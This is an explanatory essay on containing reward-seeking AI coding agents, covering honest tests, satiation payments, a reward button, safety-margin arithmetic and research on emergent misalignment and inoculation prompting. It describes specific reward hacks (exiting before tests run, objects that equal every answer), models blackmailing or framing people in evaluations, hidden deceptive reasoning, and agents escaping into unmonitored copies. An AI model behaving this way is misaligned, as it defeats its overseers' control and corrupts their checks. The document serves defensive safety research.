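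## Is a barrier that holds only for a time good enough?

Any barrier may eventually fail, but developers may not need a permanent one. They need the coding agent to behave well while people rely on its repairs, and they need a better safeguard ready before agents can get past the barrier. The case for accepting a temporary barrier is that reward-seeking agents are fairly manageable until then.

### Agents that want little and can't wait

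Alex Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, argues that fitness-seekers give developers a "wider window of relative safety" than schemers, AIs that behave well in training to gain power later.

A scheming coding agent could repair calendars honestly for years while weakening the safety tests for the next model, in the hope that the next model will share its goal. A reward-seeking agent that cares only about the current repair has no reason to do this, because next year's model can't affect today's score. It also can't benefit from saving a chance to tamper for later, so developers are likely to see clumsy attempts before skilful ones. Developers can also easily give the agent what it wants, since a reward of 1 takes almost no resources to provide.

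These advantages shrink if the agent has other motives. Mallen thinks that even a slight long-term ambition could lead an agent to sabotage later models, because it would lose hardly any reward by doing so. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents risked their own scores to help other agents, which purely selfish reward-seekers would not have done.

### Honest tests

If reward-seeking agents want only their current reward, developers may be able to identify them by offering it. In an honest test, as Redwood Research describes it, developers put the AI in an isolated environment and truthfully offer it full control of its own training, including its reward. They don't hide that they may withdraw the model if it accepts. An agent that cares only about its current reward should accept anyway.

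The agent has to believe the offer, though. It may suspect that the developers will interrupt it as soon as it accepts and train it to refuse next time. Let c be the probability it assigns to the developers keeping their word, and s its chance of earning a reward of 1 by honest work. If it gets nothing when they break their word, it accepts when c is greater than s. On a task with s = 0.7, it must be more than 70 percent confident that they will keep their word. On a hard task with s = 0.1, just over 10 percent is enough. Developers who doubt that their model trusts them should therefore attach the offer to a hard task. They should also make clear that accepting means abandoning the task, or an obedient agent may take the offer as an instruction.

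A refusal is hard to interpret. The agent may be task-seeking, or it may be a reward-seeker that doesn't believe the offer. It may also be what Mallen calls an influence-seeker, an AI that wants to keep shaping how the released model behaves and would turn down the reward to avoid being replaced.

Developers can also look for reward hacking by keeping their best grader out of training and comparing its verdicts with the training grader's. Suppose 95 percent of the agent's repairs pass the hidden tests, but engineers who carefully examine a sample find that only 70 percent fix the bug. The difference shows that the agent has learned to satisfy the tests without doing the task, although it doesn't explain why. This check works only while the engineers' verdicts stay out of training, because an agent trained on them can learn to satisfy the engineers too.

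### Paying the agent not to tamper

Developers who find a reward-seeking agent could give it most of what it wants. Redwood Research calls this satiation, and Mallen sets out a procedure for it:

1. Choose a task like those the agent will do in use.
2. Fix a neutral outcome, such as no payment, for when developers catch the agent undermining their control.
3. Choose how close the payment should come to the best outcome the developers could cheaply provide, for instance 99 percent.
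4. Through honest experiments, find a payment that the agent values about as much as a 99 percent chance of that best outcome and a 1 percent chance of the neutral one.
5. Repeat this on other tasks until the right payment is predictable.
6. In use, make the payment whenever the agent appears to cooperate, and perhaps add a small bonus for good work.

Suppose the best cheap outcome is worth 1 to the agent and the neutral outcome 0, which makes the payment worth 0.99. If the agent believes the developers will pay with probability c, cooperation is worth 0.99c. It tampers only if it thinks its chance of success is higher than 0.99c. That threshold is about 94 percent when c = 0.95 and just under 50 percent when c = 0.5.

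A reward that doesn't depend on finishing the task would give a reward-seeking agent something to lose by tampering on every task. This would help most on impossible tasks, where the agent otherwise has little to lose. Giving the reward also needn't make the model worse. If the agent wants a reward of 1 but doesn't care which model its developers release, the developers can calculate the training update that the reward would cause, apply it to a copy of the model and never use the copy.

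The first difficulty is finding out what the agent wants. Mallen tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, offering it a choice between a $50 charity donation with a $5 bonus and a 90 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model generally denied having preferences of its own. Two conversations can't show whether this was true or whether the model thought admitting to them would look bad.

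An agent that is guaranteed most of its reward may also stop trying. It already has 99 percent of what it could get, so the bonus for a thorough repair can be worth only about 0.01. Mallen reports that commenters on the proposal disagreed most about whether the agent's work would suffer. Some couldn't see why it would, while others were nearly certain that it would. More training might restore the agent's effort, but it could also teach the agent to treat the guaranteed reward as normal and want more.

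On work that is hard to check, the effect of satiation, which means giving an agent the reward it seeks, may depend on what else the agent wants. If the agent is helpful apart from its reward-seeking, satiation may free it to do careful work that no grader would notice. If it also has a hidden ambition, satiation may give that ambition more influence over its behaviour. Mallen therefore wants developers to check for ambitious motives before they try satiation.

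### A bounded reward, and the objection to it

An older proposal is to design an agent that is easy to satisfy. Nick Bostrom described it in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Steven Byrnes quotes the passage in *Reward button alignment* (2025). The agent values secret numbers that its designers generate before building it. It can't produce these numbers by altering its own records. People hand them out one at a time while it cooperates, and they can destroy the rest if it tries to seize them.

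The first token provides 99 percent of all the value the agent could get, the second provides 99 percent of what is left, and so on. Suppose that rebelling carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing every token, and cooperating carries less than a 1 percent risk of losing the next one. Rebellion is then worth at most 0.98 of the total value, while cooperation is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, from the first token alone. The agent therefore cooperates no matter how many tokens it could capture, because the later ones are worth so little.

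The difference between 0.9801 and 0.98 is tiny, and Bostrom recognised that the agent might not trust people to deliver the reward. They could change their minds, raise their standards or become unable to provide it. If the agent thinks there is a 5 percent chance of this, cooperation is worth only about 0.95, and the agent does better by rebelling at a 2 percent risk. Byrnes adds that designers no longer expect to be able to give an AI a precise goal like this one, and can only train it and see what it comes to want.

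*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves*, an If Anyone Builds It page accompanying a book on the dangers of superintelligence, objects more broadly that an AI with many motives could never be fully satisfied if even one of them had no limit. A person can get enough oxygen, for example, but someone who also wants to improve the world will always have more to do.

This objection is strongest for an agent that expects to get away with rebelling. An agent that will probably get caught risks losing its reward, and a weak desire for more, even one without limit, may not justify that risk. Satiation could therefore work for some time on an agent that nobody can fully satisfy, as long as the barrier and monitoring keep its chances of rebelling successfully low.

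### What a reward button could buy

Byrnes asks how much useful work people could get from such an agent before it broke free. In the scenario, a brain-like AI has its reward connected to a physical button on a wall. After a few presses, the AI would want more, much as a person comes to want an addictive drug. People could then get it to do almost any task by promising to press the button.

In Byrnes's example, the owner gives the AI $100,000 and promises to press the button if the AI turns the money into $1 billion. The owner withdraws the money, then waits a year before pressing the button while lawyers and accountants look for crimes or tricks. The owner doesn't have to understand how the AI made the money. The year also gives the police and the public time to discover anything the owner's staff missed.

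A customer could use the same method for the booking website by promising to give the reward only after the calendar has handled a real 29 February. That would be a much better test than an engineer's guess about which dates matter. But the delay also makes the episode much longer, with up to four years in which the agent could benefit from tampering.

The plan works only while the AI can't steal the button, manipulate its owner or send out copies of itself to gather power. Byrnes admits that an AI able to earn $1 billion on its own could probably do some of these things already, and suggests building a successful app as a more realistic task. He calls the approach a terrible plan, because a capable enough AI would take the button and try to stop people from ever interfering. One commenter on the post was less pessimistic and suggested that reward-seeking AIs could be safer at an intermediate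 stage than AIs with long-term goals, especially if each cared only about its current episode.

### How long the margin lasts

The margin is the gap between what the barrier withstands and what the agent can do. To express it as time, let A be the agent's present ability, B the ability that a breach requires, and d the time in which ability doubles. The margin lasts

d × log₂(B / A).

If a breach requires eight times the agent's present ability, that ability must double three times before the agent can get past the barrier. At the rate METR measured for task length, one doubling every 3.6 months, this would take about 11 months. The table shows how the time changes with the size of the gap and the speed of progress.

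| Ability a breach needs, relative to now | Doubling every 1.8 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 8 times | 5.4 months | 10.8 months | 21.6 months |
| 64 times | 10.8 months | 21.6 months | 43.2 months |

Making the barrier twice as hard to breach makes it last one doubling time longer. At the middle rate, developers would have to do this every 3.6 months to keep the same margin. The calculation should also start from the most capable agent behind the barrier, which the company may never have released.

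The 11-month figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured B, and task length is a poor substitute for skill at getting past barriers. METR's time horizon is based on a 50% success rate, but a much lower rate is enough for a break-in. An agent that gets past a barrier once in 200 attempts would fail by METR's standard, yet a company that allowed 1,000 such attempts should expect about five breaches.

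B can also drop suddenly, even if the agent becomes no more capable. A skilled person might need months to defeat a well-built sandbox, but only minutes after finding a password that somebody left in a shared file. Developers could get a better estimate by regularly having their strongest model attack a copy of the barrier. A successful attack would show that the margin had gone, but if the attack failed, the barrier could still have flaws that the model missed.

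### When the warning comes

If the developers catch the coding agent trying to rewrite its tests, Mallen thinks a race with other companies puts them in a "triple bind". They can release a model they know is misaligned, train it harder against the warning signs, or stop and fall behind. OpenAI stopped using its internal model in July 2026, but only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

Training against signs of reward-seeking makes them go away, but the agent may have learned only which attempts people notice, or that supposedly honest tests are traps. Mallen worries that repeating this training favours agents that hide their reward-seeking, and eventually influence-seekers and schemers, which have a reason to pass every inspection.

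Selection can have this effect even if no individual model learns to hide. Imagine 100 candidate models, of which 60 are task-seeking, 30 seek reward openly and 10 conceal what they want. A test catches 90 percent of the open reward-seekers and 5 percent of the concealed models, and the developers discard those it catches. On average, that leaves 60 task-seeking models, 3 open reward-seekers and 9.5 concealed models. The share of misaligned models has fallen from 40 to about 17 percent, but about three-quarters of those remaining are concealed, up from a quarter. If the developers retrain the models they catch instead of discarding them, some may learn concealment as well.

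Training can also hide a problem even when the model has no plan to deceive. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code, which made them give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After further training on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation, the models passed standard tests but still gave harmful answers when a question contained a cue from the insecure-code training, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string.

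Learning from failures also assumes that developers can recover from them. If an agent overwrites one score, developers can throw away the result and repair the barrier. Mallen is more worried about an agent that starts running unmonitored copies of itself on the company's computers. Those copies could plan their next steps and would have a reason to hide how they got there. If they gained lasting control of the training system, developers might not get another chance to improve the barrier, even if they had recovered from every milder breach.

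### What one learned hack can cost

A breach during training can do harm that outlasts it. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) provides evidence of this. The researchers told models about ways to cheat, either in the instructions or through invented documents, and then trained them on Anthropic's own coding tasks, where the cheats worked. In one cheat, the program quits before any test can run and reports success. In another, the model's code returns an object that counts as equal to every correct answer. Models that learned to cheat also developed other bad behavior that the training had never rewarded, including sabotaging safety research, cooperating with malicious people and pretending to be aligned.

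In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect outside Anthropic with the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and described two dishonest ways to pass them. The models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. Jose and Stastny then averaged ten measures of misconduct into a single score, where higher is worse. In one test, the model could blackmail someone to stop the company from installing a monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules so that the firm would expand the model's role. Models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly higher than models that were trained the same way but never learned to cheat.

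The effect is stronger in some experiments than in others. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce it at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models. The models learned to cheat under most training settings, even though the instructions asked them not to, but their broader misconduct was inconsistent. When the instructions described the cheats, the worst run misbehaved in 6.4 percent of tests overall and framed the colleague in 27 percent. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, hardly changed. When some of the models learned about the cheats from invented documents instead, one framed the colleague in 65 percent of tests.

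Developers who find that a barrier failed during training have to fix it and check what else the model has learned. They may also have to go back to a copy of the model saved before the failure.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can make learned hacks less harmful by changing the training instructions. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) changed them to ask explicitly for the unwanted behaviour, such as code that works only on the visible tests. Developers remove this permission after training. In four settings, models trained this way picked up less of the unwanted behaviour and learned the intended skills almost as well. This is probably because a model with permission to cheat can do so without learning to disregard what people want.

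MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prevented most of the wider misconduct. Jose and Stastny got the same result. Their inoculated models cheated just as often in training but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. But Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

The inoculation wording has to be in the training instructions. Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model beforehand, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, worse than with no inoculation.

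Dubiński and colleagues found that even successfully inoculated models could misbehave when they saw instructions resembling the inoculation prompt, including ones with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller, but didn't disappear, when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples that included reasoning, as they probably do in commercial reinforcement learning.

Inoculation is also hard to combine with a barrier. The prompts that protect best also encourage the unwanted behaviour most strongly, so the agent will attempt it more often during training. That may be acceptable when the agent is adding special cases to a calendar function, but few developers would want to tell a capable agent that it is welcome to attack the machine that grades it. Inoculation is therefore better suited to gaming and mild tampering inside a sandbox than to break-ins that could harm other people.

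### Making the time usable

An 11-month margin helps only if developers can notice a problem, decide what to do and put a replacement in place in that time. Suppose they need two months to detect a change in the agent's behaviour, one to agree on a response and six to introduce something better. That takes nine months and leaves less than two to spare. If ability doubles every 1.8 months instead, the margin is only 5.4 months, which is too short.

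Detection can't rely on a model's statements about itself. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, every test of the document-trained model's opinions indicated that it had absorbed the intended belief, but it still turned out badly. A model's written reasoning can also mislead. When Golechha and colleagues penalised a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, a common practice in training, it learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Developers therefore need evidence from the agent's behaviour, such as honest tests and careful grading that they never use for training.

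Developers also need to decide in advance what would make them stop. Mallen points out that people may get used to misbehaviour that worsens gradually, and that no single incident may look bad enough to justify a pause. A rule written before the race gets close could, for instance, require developers to halt training after two confirmed attempts to alter a grader, until outsiders have examined the model. Stopping achieves little if developers then train the attempts away and carry on.

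Finding a replacement for the barrier is the hardest part. Mallen thinks the eventual aim has to be agents that don't seek fitness at all, and would put about 30 percent of the effort on this problem into alignment, including better grading and inoculation prompting. About 15 percent would go to controls designed for fitness-seekers, and 10 percent to forms of cooperation such as satiation and honest tests.

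Developers might ask the agent itself to design the replacement, which Byrnes considers the most defensible use of a reward button. People would press the button if they liked the agent's plan for aligning its successors. But a plan that merely convinced them would earn the agent the same reward as one that worked, and experts already disagree about which alignment plans are sound. A second copy of the agent could argue against the plan, with people rewarding whichever copy was more persuasive, but both copies would gain from taking control of the buttons. Byrnes expects them to find that easier than solving alignment and explaining the solution to people. Developers would have to check the plan themselves, and the months they spent doing so would use up some of the time before the barrier fails.
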